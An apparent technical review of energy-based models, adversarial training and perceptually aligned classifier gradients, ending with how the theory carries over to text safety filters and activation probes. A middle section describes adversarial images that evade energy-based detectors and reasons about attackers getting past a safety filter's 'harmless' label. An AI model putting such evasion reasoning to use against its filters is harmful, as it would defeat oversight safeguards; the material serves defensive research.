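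The resulting joint energy-based model (JEM) classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The same kind of network reached 95.8% with ordinary training, but most of the difference came from removing batch normalization, which makes the output for one image depend on the others processed with it. JEM's generated images had an FID of 38.4 (lower is better), compared with about 25 for dedicated image generators of the time. Splitting the training objective into p(x|y) and p(y) instead reduced accuracy to 30.1%.

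Training was also unstable. Sometimes the sampler drew an image from the buffer with a much higher energy than the rest. Its gradient was orders of magnitude larger than normal and wrecked the model. Clipping the gradients or ignoring the unusual images either failed to stabilize training or made the model worse. The team mostly restarted from a saved copy with a different random seed, and late in training they doubled the number of sampling steps.

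A replication by Knopov (2026), published in *Discover Computing*, used the doubled number of steps from the beginning. All four runs, two with the original sampler and two with a variant, still collapsed between epochs 115 and 132 of a planned 150. (An epoch is one pass through the training images.) Before collapsing, the better of the two runs with the original sampler matched the published accuracy almost exactly, at 92.88%, but its FID was 44.5, compared with the published 38.4.

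Knopov also compared the energies of CIFAR-10 images with those of SVHN, photographs of house numbers that were not in the model's training data. In one run, the house numbers had the lower average energy at five of the seven saved checkpoints. The order reversed between epochs 105 and 115, while accuracy fell only from 92.9% to 92.5%. So even when training includes a term for the density, accuracy is a poor guide to whether the energy is right.

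The original JEM ranked the two datasets in the correct order, but not reliably. For a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image and house number, JEM's density was higher for the CIFAR-10 image 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinary classifier with no generative training did better, as its highest label probability was larger for the CIFAR-10 image 93% of the time.

### What adversarial training changes

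Adversarial training might shape the energy without a separate generative term. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, start from the fact that the cross-entropy loss for label y is a difference of energies:

loss = E(x, y) − E(x)

An attack changes the image to increase the classifier's loss. During training on CIFAR-10, the attacks raised E(x, y), the joint energy of the image with its correct label, and each weight update lowered it again at the attacked image. Repeating this many times lowers the high-energy spots around real images. The joint energy there ends up low and fairly flat, whereas in an ordinary classifier it was steep, and its lowest region was some distance from the real image. A sampler that moves toward lower energy is then more likely to stop near realistic images.

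However, the loss doesn't require this result. Adding the same function of x to all logits changes E(x, y) and E(x) equally, so it cancels from the loss on both clean and attacked images. Adversarial training with cross-entropy therefore leaves the density as undetermined as ordinary training does. If robust networks have better energies, the cause must be how such networks and their optimizers behave in practice. Measurements by Zhu and colleagues fit this explanation. They found that weight updates raised E(x) about as often as they lowered it, and they conclude that classification training doesn't optimize E(x) well.

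The team also estimated how closely each logit's gradient matches the true class score. Their measure equals the squared mismatch plus an unknown constant, so lower is better. It was 6.97 for an ordinary classifier, 2.83 after adversarial training and 0.33 for JEM. But a flat energy would get 0, and the true score would get a negative number. All three networks therefore matched the true score less closely than a zero gradient would. The improvement from 6.97 to 2.83 shows that the gradients became smaller or smoother.

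Random noise had a similar effect to adversarial training but required larger changes to the images. Zhu and colleagues trained otherwise ordinary classifiers with three strengths of noise and then generated images from them. With the strongest noise, about 24 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, some cars, birds and ships were recognizable. With a third of that noise, any objects were hard to make out, although the classifiers were about equally accurate on clean images. Zhu and colleagues argue that the changes must be larger because random noise only sometimes reaches the high-energy points near an image, while an attack moves directly toward them.

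In *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues measured how much an attack changed E(x) for eight robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose accuracy under attack ranged from 49% to 71%. The energy tended to change less for the more robust classifiers. During standard adversarial training, the energies of clean and attacked images diverged late in training, just as the classifier's errors on attacked test images began to rise.

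The energies of real robust networks seem to contain some useful information. When Mirza and colleagues used E(x) to weight the training images, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, rose from 24.6% to 25.4%. This gain is small and concerns images in or near the training data. Adversarial training only searches within a small distance of real images, so an energy that is flat around every real image could still be far too low elsewhere.

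### How good are the samples?

Published figures for image quality depend heavily on the starting image. Mirza and colleagues generated images from one robust CIFAR-10 classifier using several kinds of starting image. Random static gave an FID of 357, meaning the results bore little resemblance to real images. Random draws with the average colours and patterns of the wanted class gave 65. These draws are based on the training data and already look like blurred members of the class, so part of the improvement is not due to the classifier.

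This may help explain why FID varies so much among adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. Zhu and colleagues report 60.9, Mirza's team reports 45.2, and *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (Korst and Asadulaev, 2022) reports 85.1. The networks and the attacks used in training differed too, so these numbers don't isolate a single cause.

More robust classifiers don't reliably produce better samples. Mirza and colleagues compared two classifiers trained against attacks that limit the change to each colour value. The newer one was more accurate under attack, at 71% against 49%, but had a worse FID, 97 against 72. When the training attacks instead limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, the newer method had the better FID, 31 against 45. So sample quality seems to depend on the measure of change used in training as well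 as the degree of robustness.

### Adversarial images with low energy

A filter that uses energy as a second check, rejecting inputs that look too improbable, could miss adversarial images. In *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, Beadini and Masi (2023) tested ordinary, non-robust image classifiers with a standard attack that aims for any wrong label. The adversarial images had lower energies than the real ones, so they looked more probable, and more attack steps lowered the energies further. This is the opposite of what would be expected if attacks push images off the data manifold, as is often thought.

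The formula for the loss shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct label has a logit of 3 and the only other label has a logit of 0. The energy is −3.05 and the loss is 0.05. If the attack raises the wrong logit to 10, the loss grows to 7.0, and the energy falls to −10.0 because it depends mostly on the largest logit. Under the classifier's energy function, the altered image is about a thousand times as probable as the original. If the attack had instead fooled the classifier by lowering the correct logit to −4, the energy would have risen to −0.02.

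Because the adversarial images had unusually low energies, Beadini and Masi could reverse the check and flag images below a threshold. On Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, this caught 98.2% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 1.4% of real ones. But an attack designed to evade the detector produced images whose energies largely overlapped with those of real images, and it still reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

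Mirza and colleagues found that other attacks change the energy differently. On a non-robust CIFAR-10 classifier, attacks aimed at one chosen wrong label tended to raise the energy, and some others left it almost unchanged. An attacker trying to get past a safety filter also wants one particular label, "harmless", so the low energies that Beadini and Masi found may not carry over to that case. This is an inference, because none of these experiments used a safety filter. Either way, a normal or low energy doesn't guarantee that an input is genuine.

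### Models trained to classify and generate

If neither ordinary nor adversarial classification training determines the density, a developer who wants a robust classifier with a usable energy has to train for both robustness and the energy. Korst and Asadulaev added adversarial training to an improved version of JEM. They report that training became more stable and FID fell from 48.3 to 41.2, but that their model tended to generate less varied images than standard energy-based models.

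Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), from *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), drops the unstable Langevin step. It starts from a classifier that has already had adversarial training and continues training it with two losses. The first is the usual adversarial classification loss. The second trains the network to tell real images from altered ones, using the sigmoid of −E(x) as its estimate of the probability that an image is real. To make the altered images, DAT takes photographs from outside the dataset, chooses a label for each, and changes the photograph step by step to raise that label's logit. Adding the same amount to all of an image's logits doesn't change the cross-entropy, but it does change the sigmoid estimate, so the second loss removes the freedom to shift them.

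However, it doesn't make the energy a density. Yin and colleagues prove that in the ideal case the network's best possible estimate on real images is 0.5, because the altered photographs have become indistinguishable from them. The sigmoid of −E(x) is 0.5 only when E(x) = 0, so the energy is the same for every possible real image. It can therefore show which images can occur but not how common they are. Among real images, its gradient would be zero rather than the score. Yin and colleagues consider this a significant theoretical limitation. They also note that real training uses a limited number of steps, far from the ideal case, and that the generated images were varied.

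Adversarial training helps keep this process stable. In ImageNet experiments by Yin's team, the logit gradients stayed bounded with an adversarial classification loss but grew by orders of magnitude late in the joint training with an ordinary one. This benefit to the energy function doesn't depend on the gradients already resembling scores.

The table gives Yin and colleagues' figures for several image classifiers. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a suite of strong attacks. The attacks can move an image a straight-line distance of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet. Either limit amounts to roughly two brightness steps per colour value if the change is spread evenly. SADA-JEM is a later, more stable version of JEM, and EGC is an energy-based model trained as a diffusion model. FID figures aren't comparable between the two datasets.

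| Model | Accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| JEM | 92.9 | 40.5 | 38.4 |
| SADA-JEM | 95.5 | 31.9 | 9.4 |
| EGC | 95.9 | not reported | 3.3 |
| Adversarial training only | 92.4 | 75.7 | 28.4 |
| DAT | 91.9 | 75.8 | 9.1 |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| EGC | 78.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Adversarial training only, ResNet-50 | 64.9 | 40.0 | 15.1 |
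| DAT, ResNet-50 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 6.9 |
| Adversarial training only, ConvNeXt-L | 78.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| DAT, ConvNeXt-L | 75.8 | 56.4 | 3.3 |

On CIFAR-10 and with the smaller ImageNet network, ResNet-50, DAT greatly improved the samples and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. The apparent gain in robust accuracy for the larger network, ConvNeXt-L, is misleading because its starting classifier was trained against attacks that limit the change to each colour value, while DAT's training and the test both used attacks that limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

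DAT's FID of 3.3 on ImageNet matches that of VAR-d16, a dedicated image generator, and beats the 4.6 of Dhariwal and Nichol's guided diffusion model. But DAT generates its images by altering real photographs of other things, which already have natural textures and lighting. Yin and colleagues report reasonable quality when they train from pure noise instead, so the photographs help but are not essential.

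The extra training was brief, lasting less than one pass through the training images for ResNet-50, after 90 passes of adversarial training. Plausibly, the robust classifier already had most of the features needed for generation and mainly lacked a properly shaped energy. Alternatively, one short round of generative training may simply be very effective. A fair test would give a non-robust classifier the same extra training, but that would probably be hard to do, because Yin's team saw gradients grow when they left out the adversarial loss.

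EGC generated good ImageNet samples but kept only 13.6% accuracy under attack, a third of the adversarially trained ResNet-50's. So a classifier that can generate convincing images isn't necessarily hard to fool. SADA-JEM also generated much better samples than JEM but had lower robust accuracy. JEM's robust accuracy of 40.5% depends on the type of attack. When Zhu and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255, JEM classified only 6.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

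With DAT, improving the samples eventually lowers accuracy. Raising the number of generation steps during training from 40 to 50 improved the CIFAR-10 FID from 9.1 to 7.6, but accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points and robust accuracy by 1.1. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, from 72.2% to 65.8%, while DAT improved the FID from 23.6 to 10.7. The model was also generally worse at detecting unfamiliar images than RATIO, an older robust classifier trained specifically for that task.

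Classification-denoising networks, introduced in 2024, do both tasks in one network and offer another way to determine the energy. By Tweedie's formula, a correct denoiser gives the score of the noisy images, so a denoising loss can determine the slope of the energy at each noise level. In the ideal case, this loss would distinguish common images from rare ones, whereas DAT's second loss only separates real images from generated ones.

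## What the input gradients of robust classifiers look like

Researchers noticed that robust image classifiers had unusual gradients before anyone linked those gradients to the score. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) displayed the gradient of a classifier's loss as a picture, with one value for each pixel. For ordinary networks, the picture looked like static. For adversarially trained networks, it followed edges and other visible features of the object, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping the values. The contrast appeared on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet. Researchers now call input gradients "perceptually aligned" if they highlight features that a person would associate with the class.

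Tsipras and colleagues also used the gradients to change test images step by step, raising the classifier's loss and allowing a much larger total change than in training. On CIFAR-10, the limit was a straight-line distance of 4.7, compared with 0.314 in training. With an ordinary network, the results looked like noisy copies of the originals, but with a robust one they often looked like examples of another class, and blending them with the originals gave plausible images in between. They showed these results as pictures, without measuring the resemblance, and called the gradient experiments "only exploratory".

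A toy model in the same paper gives a possible reason. Suppose one feature of an image agrees with the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features each follow a bell curve with variance 1, centred at +0.03 for one label and −0.03 for the other. Each of these is almost useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it identifies the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 can move the average from +0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. Adversarial training makes the classifier use the single strong feature instead, which lowers its accuracy to 95% but keeps it there under attack. People ignore tiny changes to an image, so Tsipras and colleagues expect robustly trained classifiers to rely on features that people also use.

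### Generating images with one classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues turned the effect into a way of generating images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). Their ImageNet classifier was a standard network, ResNet-50, trained against attacks that could move an image by a distance of up to 3. To make an image of a chosen class, they did the following:

1. They computed the average and covariance of the pixel values in the class's training images, and drew a random starting image from the bell curve with those values. This gives a blurry patch with the typical colours of the class.
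2. They computed the gradient of the classifier's loss for the chosen class and moved the image by a step of size 1 in the direction that lowered the loss.
3. They repeated the second step 60 times, keeping the image within a distance of 40 from where it started.

A distance of 40, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each colour value by about 26 of the 255 brightness steps, while the training attacks changed each by about 2. So the method follows the gradient far beyond the region that adversarial training covers. It adds no fresh noise, so all the variety comes from the starting images. Unlike Langevin dynamics, it wouldn't sample from a density even if the gradient were a perfect score.

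Santurkar and colleagues measured quality with the Inception Score, which is higher when a separate classifier labels the images confidently and gives them varied labels. On ImageNet their images scored 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and below the 332 of real photographs. On CIFAR-10 they scored 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.2. BigGAN did better on ImageNet when measured by FID, where lower is better, scoring 7.4 against the robust classifier's 36.0. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too, so the separate classifier is likely to be overconfident about them. The FID is therefore the fairer measure here, and by that measure the images were clearly worse than BigGAN's.

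The classifier that produced these images classified only 45% of real images correctly, so a classifier doesn't need to be accurate to produce recognizable images. A robust classifier for a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes could also fill in missing patches and sharpen small images. However, its sharpened images were barely closer to the originals than those from ordinary interpolation (21.5 decibels on a standard measure, compared with 21.3 for interpolation).

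One failure fits the theory that a classifier learns only what separates its classes. The team trained a classifier to distinguish horses from zebras, using attacks that limit the change to each colour value. Its gradient did not turn zebras into plausible horses, and the classifier seemed to associate horses with blue sky. A classifier trained on the same photographs, with attacks limited by straight-line distance instead, gave much better translations.

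Later figures confirm that a classifier can be hard to fool without having useful gradients. In ImageNet tests by Yin and colleagues, an adversarially trained WRN-50-4 was more accurate under attack than the smaller ResNet-50 (45.9% against 40.0%), but its gradients gave a much worse FID (37.3 against 15.1). The FID of 44.5 listed for ConvNeXt-L was obtained with zero steps, so it presumably describes the unaltered starting photographs, and following that network's gradient brought no improvement.

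### The same effect under randomized smoothing

Adversarial training uses images altered along the network's own gradients, so the effect might have been specific to that method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing. They used an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained on images with added noise, whose standard deviation was half the full brightness range. At each step, they averaged the gradient of the target class's logit over 20 noisy copies of the current image, then moved the image along that average.

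The images came to resemble the target class, as they had with adversarial training, but they often lacked global coherence. One picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. With noise that had a standard deviation of 1.0, the process tended to produce a single object, while at 0.25 it scattered parts of the object around the image. A plausible reason is that heavy noise destroys small details, so the classifier has to rely on larger shapes.

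Kaur and colleagues judged the images by eye. They also trained every base network they compared for robustness before smoothing it, so their experiment doesn't separate the effects of training and averaging. The distinction matters because the identity between classifier gradients and scores applies to noise training but not, in general, to averaging.

### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues offered the first detailed explanation. At any point on the data manifold, the surface near which real images lie, we can split a small change into a part that runs along the surface and a part that leaves it at a right angle. Their first definition concerns how the classifier reacts to each part. They add random Gaussian noise to an image and compute:

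off-manifold ratio = average squared change in output from the off-manifold part of the noise / average squared change in output from all of the noise

A classifier is off-manifold robust if this ratio is small. Their second definition splits the input gradient in the same way:

gradient ratio = squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part / squared length of the gradient

If the gradient ratio is 0, the gradient runs exactly along the manifold, and a small step along it produces another realistic image. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two ratios become equal as the noise approaches zero.

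For example, suppose real images lie along a horizontal line in a plane, and the classifier's output rises by 3 per unit along the line and by 1 per unit away from it. The gradient ratio is 1 / (9 + 1) = 0.1. If noise has variance v in each direction, the mean squared change in output is 9v from its horizontal part and v from its vertical part, so the off-manifold ratio is also v / (9v + v) = 0.1. The general proof extends this calculation to more dimensions. The two ratios can differ for larger noise, because the output may not change linearly over larger distances, and noise that moves an image off a curved manifold may land it on another part of the manifold.

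The theorem is geometric and holds for any smooth classifier, robust or not, so it doesn't explain why robust training should produce a small ratio.

### Which part of the image the gradient should follow

A second theorem concerns the ideal classifier, whose output is the true posterior. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal (the pixels that carry information about the label) and a distractor (the remaining pixels). If cats and dogs appear in front of the same range of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. The theorem is that the ideal classifier's gradient lies on the signal manifold, meaning that it runs along the data manifold and is zero on the distractor.

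The proof uses the identity from noise training, in which the gradient of the log-posterior equals one class's score minus a weighted average of all the class scores. Each class score runs along the manifold, so this difference does too. The distractor contributes the same term to every class score, so that term cancels.

This needs a stronger condition than the paper's definition of a distractor, which only requires the distractor to have the same distribution under every label. As with the pair of correlated numbers discussed earlier, a feature can meet that requirement but still affect the log-odds because it helps interpret another feature. In a photograph, for example, background brightness might be unrelated to whether the animal is a cat or a dog, but still help in judging the colour of its fur.

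The claim that the gradient runs along the manifold also has an exception. Suppose images of two classes lie on parallel horizontal lines, at heights of 0 and 0.1, and are otherwise distributed identically. With noise of variance 0.01, an image at height 0 has a vertical score of 0 under the lower class and 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 under the upper one. The difference between the two classes' scores is perpendicular to the lines. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) makes the related argument that if the classes overlap along the manifold, even the best classifier has to use directions that leave it. So the theorem best describes tasks where the classes differ visibly, like cats and dogs, and may fail where they differ only in a faint detail.

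Some tasks have no distractor. Ordinary digit images have blank backgrounds, and in a dataset with hundreds of varied classes almost any background is informative. The whole image is then signal, so Srinivas and colleagues warn that we can't expect even the ideal gradient to single out one meaningful region.

### Why an even-handed penalty has uneven effects

Robust training penalizes sensitivity equally in every direction, without using any information about where the manifold is. Srinivas and colleagues use gradient-norm regularization to explain why the off-manifold part of the input gradient still shrinks more than the on-manifold part. This method adds the squared length of the input gradient, times a constant, to the usual loss. By Pythagoras' theorem, the penalty is the sum of a term for the on-manifold part and a term for the off-manifold part. Reducing the on-manifold part makes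 the training images harder to tell apart, so the penalty competes with the classification loss. All the training images lie on the manifold, so reducing the off-manifold part doesn't increase that loss.

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two weights, trained on images whose second coordinate is always 0. The classification loss never changes the second weight, because that weight always multiplies 0. If it starts at 0.5, ordinary training leaves it there, and an attacker can change the output by moving the image along the second coordinate. Any penalty on the input gradient, however weak, eventually shrinks the second weight to 0. The first weight settles where the penalty and the classification loss balance. Adversarial training should act similarly, because the worst small change to an image raises the loss by roughly the size of the change times the length of the input gradient.

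In a deep network, the two parts of the gradient depend on the same weights, so training may be unable to reduce one without affecting the other. The argument also concerns the data manifold, whereas the ideal gradient lies on the signal manifold. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the argument may not be exact and that they have no rigorous explanation for why robust training leads to off-manifold robustness.

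*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) studies training with noise. It proves that as the noise variance increases, the training loss changes at a rate that depends on a gradient-alignment term, and treats this as evidence that robust learning has generative properties. But the formula holds for any network weights, so it doesn't determine what gradients a trained network will have.

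### Measuring the resemblance

Srinivas and colleagues tested their account on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They trained it with four methods, each at many strengths: gradient-norm regularization, noise training, a penalty on how much noise changes the output, and adversarial training. They call the second method randomized smoothing, but its formula averages the loss over noisy copies, which is noise training. To locate the manifold, they trained an autoencoder, which compresses each image to 128 numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Varying those numbers slightly shows which directions run along the manifold near a given image.

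They then changed images by a fixed amount, either along the manifold or away from it, and recorded how much the outputs changed. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to changes away from the manifold than to changes along it. Stronger training steadily reduced the sensitivity to changes away from the manifold, while the sensitivity along it stayed about the same, as expected from the argument about penalties. Beyond a certain strength, the sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy fell steeply with it.

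To compare gradients with scores, the team took a score estimate from a diffusion model, using Tweedie's formula. They measured the resemblance with LPIPS, which passes two images through an image-recognition network and compares the resulting activations. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity well. As training became more robust, the gradients looked more like the score, up to a peak at intermediate strength, and then less. The team distinguishes three regimes:

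| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Visual similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High at first, then falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than along the manifold | Roughly constant | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Drops sharply | Falling |

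The middle regime is named after the ideal, or Bayes-optimal, classifier. An ideal classifier's output must change when an image of a cat is changed into an image of a dog, so a network whose output stays the same is too robust. Srinivas and colleagues recommend against exceeding the ideal classifier's robustness and criticize robustness benchmarks for not distinguishing changes along the manifold from changes away from it.

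On ImageNet, the gradients of existing adversarially trained ResNet18 networks also resembled the score more closely as robustness increased. The team trained its own such networks on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images, and there the resemblance declined when the adversarial training was too strong.

A last experiment tested the distractor theory. Each image contained a handwritten digit and the letter "A", placed at random above or below it. Only the digit determined the label, so the letter was a known distractor. The team added noise to one or the other and compared the effects. An ordinary ResNet18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was much less sensitive to noise on the letter. The result supports the theory, but the letter was the same in every image, which makes it far easier to ignore than the background of a photograph.

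### How much the measurements prove

Visual similarity is a weak test of whether two gradients agree. If a gradient alternates between +1 and −1 from one column of pixels to the next, shifting it sideways by one pixel reverses every sign. The two versions look the same to a person, and LPIPS could rate them as nearly identical, but following one would undo the effect of following the other. Zhu and colleagues compared the vectors themselves and found that the gradients of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier matched the true class score less closely than a gradient of zero would.

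The ImageNet comparison also differs from the theory, in which the ideal classifier's gradient is a difference between scores. Srinivas and colleagues instead compared the gradient of one class's logit with the score of that class. They justify this as an approximation on the grounds that both vectors lie on the same data manifold, but two vectors can lie along the same 128-dimensional surface and still be at right angles to each other. The class score also contains the background, which should vanish from the ideal gradient according to the theory, so even a perfect classifier's gradient would not match it.

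The main comparison on CIFAR-10 was between the sum of all the logits' gradients and the score of the distribution of all images. That sum measures only how the logits rise and fall together. The class probabilities don't depend on this shared change, so the classification loss doesn't constrain it, and any resemblance to the score must come from how robust networks happen to learn. The team repeated the test with single classes and found no qualitative difference.

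Off-manifold robustness does not establish that most of a classifier's gradient lies along the manifold. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the estimated manifold has 128 dimensions, which leaves 2,944 directions off the manifold. If on-manifold and off-manifold changes had the same length, as a fixed size implies, a network that reacts half as strongly to the average off-manifold change would still have about 85% of its squared gradient length off the manifold, because there are 23 times as many off-manifold directions. The reaction would have to be less than about a fifth as strong for most of the squared gradient length to lie along the manifold.

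In the toy model with 10,000 weak features, the ideal classifier's log-odds have a slope of 0.06 along each weak feature. Robust training removes those slopes, which may make the classifier's gradient easier for a person to interpret but moves it further from the true difference of scores. Whether robust training moves a network towards the ideal classifier or away from it therefore depends on whether the fragile features carry real information about the label. The accuracy curves on CIFAR-10 suggest that moderate robust training removes little useful information, but they can't rule out such a loss.

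### Newer tests and uses

Classifiers can also produce pictures without robust training. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used ordinary versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Changing an image's pixels directly to match a caption produced noise-like patterns, so they built the image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel stretched over the whole frame up to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers at once. At each of 100 steps, they averaged the gradient over 32 copies of the image, each shifted and with added noise. This produced recognizable volcanoes and city scenes.

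The added noise makes this partly a form of randomized smoothing, applied during generation to a model that had no robust training. Fort and Whitaker found that the noise and shifts were not enough without the layers, which steer the process towards the mix of coarse and fine detail found in photographs. They show selected pictures and report no FID, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Still, an ordinary model evidently contains much of the visual information, and robust training lets a much simpler procedure extract it.

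*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) helps explain why ordinary CLIP needs this extra guidance. It examines the set of all images that a network accepts as examples of a given concept. Samples from CLIP's set for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise, and so did samples from its set for a string of random letters. More robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions. Recognizable pictures are presumably a tiny part of what ordinary CLIP accepts, so an unguided search almost never ends at one.

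Adversarially trained CLIP encoders don't need the layers. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, researchers adjusted an image until the encoder gave it the same features as a target photograph. Different random starting points produced different images with the same content, some of them mirrored. The effect therefore isn't limited to classifiers with a fixed list of labels.

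In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) use robust gradients to correct another generator's errors. Their generator, a flow model, turns noise into an image over a series of steps but drifts slightly from the correct path. They run real images backwards through it to find paths that end in real images, then train a classifier to distinguish points on those paths from points on the generator's own. The classifier's gradient moves each new image towards the better path. An ideal classifier's gradient is proportional to the difference between the two groups' scores, which is the correction needed, so the classifier doesn't need a full density. The team uses adversarial training and a separate alignment term to keep the gradients stable. Their corrections, including a version based on a score model, improved FID on CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet images.

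*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) trains a classifier to generate images as well. The method searches for adversarial images with high energy and trains the network to lower their energy towards that of clean images. It also trains on generated images. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reverse the usual order by training for aligned gradients to see whether robustness follows, which matters for making filters hard to fool.

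There is also evidence that robust networks resemble generative models internally. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compared the representations of robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with those of a diffusion model, and found that more robust classifiers tended to have representations more similar to the diffusion model's. But developers often train the most robust classifiers on many synthetic images, which could cause the similarity by itself. The best robust classifiers are also more accurate on ordinary images, which is another possible cause.

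A classifier can have human-looking gradients without making human-like decisions. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested leading robust ImageNet classifiers in pairs. An automated search varied the input of an image generator until the two classifiers confidently assigned the picture to different classes. People labelled these pictures consistently, but the individual classifiers mostly agreed with them only at chance level. The test limits the classifiers' average agreement with people, because two classifiers that disagree can't both match the human answer. Still, the search found realistic pictures that people classify easily and that a leading robust classifier confidently gets wrong. It used no gradients, so it could find such errors even in a classifier whose gradients look sensible.

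## How the theory applies to text filters and activation probes

Text is discrete, so a text filter's output has no gradient with respect to the words, and a distribution over texts has no score in the usual sense. But Bayes' rule doesn't require continuous inputs, so much of the argument still applies if something else replaces the gradient.

### Ratios between neighbouring texts

Meng, Ermon and colleagues (2022), in *Concrete Score Matching*, replace the gradient with a list of comparisons. They first choose the neighbours of each input, which for text are usually all the texts that differ from it by one token. The "Concrete score" of a text x has one entry for each neighbour x′:

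(p(x′) − p(x)) / p(x)

An entry of 2 means that the neighbour is three times as probable as x. Meng's team proves that these entries determine the whole distribution if a chain of neighbours connects every pair of inputs, because multiplying the probability ratios along a chain gives the ratio between its ends. For continuous inputs, dividing the entries by the distance to the neighbours gives the ordinary score as that distance shrinks to zero.

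The identity between classifier gradients and scores has a counterpart for ratios. Writing Bayes' rule for x′ and for x and dividing one by the other gives:

p(y|x′) / p(y|x) = [p(x′|y) / p(x|y)] / [p(x′) / p(x)]

Suppose a filter assigns a harm probability of 0.001 to "how do I kill a process" and 0.9 to "how do I kill a person", a ratio of 900. If the "process" version is 50 times as common among all prompts, then the "person" version is 900 / 50 = 18 times as common among harmful prompts. The filter provides only the ratio of 900, so the overall frequencies have to come from another source, such as a language model.

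*Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* (2024) uses this rule to steer generators of discrete data. These generators change a sequence at certain rates. The method multiplies the rate of each change by the classifier's output after the change divided by its output before. As in classifier guidance for images, the generator supplies everything the classes share.

Text is easier than images in one respect. An image classifier can have accurate outputs but a badly wrong gradient, as Sahu and colleagues showed with their tiny ripples. For text, the theory uses a ratio of two outputs instead of a gradient, and if each output is accurate to within 1%, the ratio is accurate to within about 2%. But the filter also has to be accurate on neighbouring prompts, and most of them are nonsense that no training set contains. For example, "How do I kill a the" is as close to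 the original prompt as "How do I kill a person".

Ratios also take a lot of computation. An image classifier's whole gradient can be computed in one backward pass, but a text filter has to process each neighbour (a text that differs by one token) separately. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about two million neighbours. Comparing the prompt with every text of the same length would take 10^100 ratios, and *Efficient Perplexity Bound and Ratio Matching in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives this exponential growth as the reason text diffusion models estimate ratios only between neighbours.

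### Noise on token vectors and activations

Engineers can also keep the gradient by adding Gaussian noise to the token vectors and training a classifier on the noisy vectors. The original identity then holds exactly for those vectors. However, real tokens are isolated points in the vector space, so the gradient is informative only if the noise is large enough for noisy versions of different tokens to overlap.

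For example, suppose a position in the text can hold only two tokens, with vectors at 0 and 1 on a line. The token at 1 appears there in 80% of harmful texts and 20% of harmless ones, and harmful and harmless texts are equally common. Replacing the token at 0 with the one at 1 raises the log-odds of harm from −1.39 to 1.39. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the ideal classifier's slope at 0 is practically zero, because a noisy value slightly above 0 still almost certainly came from the token at 0. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the slope is 1.27 and points towards the more harmful token. So noise faint enough to remove only fine texture from an image filter could leave a text filter's gradients with no useful information about which words are harmful.

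In the ideal case, a probe trained on noisy activations has a gradient equal to a difference of scores, which describe the distribution of activations. The mathematics still applies in full, but following these scores would usually lead to an activation vector that no text produces, so it would not give a readable example.

### Masking

Masking hides some of the tokens, and a network learns to predict them from the rest. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, treat this as the text equivalent of adding Gaussian noise. If each token stays visible with probability α, a text produces a given masked version of itself with probability:

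α^(number of visible tokens) × (1 − α)^(number of hidden tokens)

With α = 0.7, a ten-token text has a probability of about 0.0022 of producing a particular masked version with three tokens hidden. A text that differs in even one of the visible tokens could not have produced that version. Masking therefore removes all information about the hidden tokens but leaves the visible ones unchanged, whereas with Gaussian noise, any clean image could have produced a given noisy one, however improbably.

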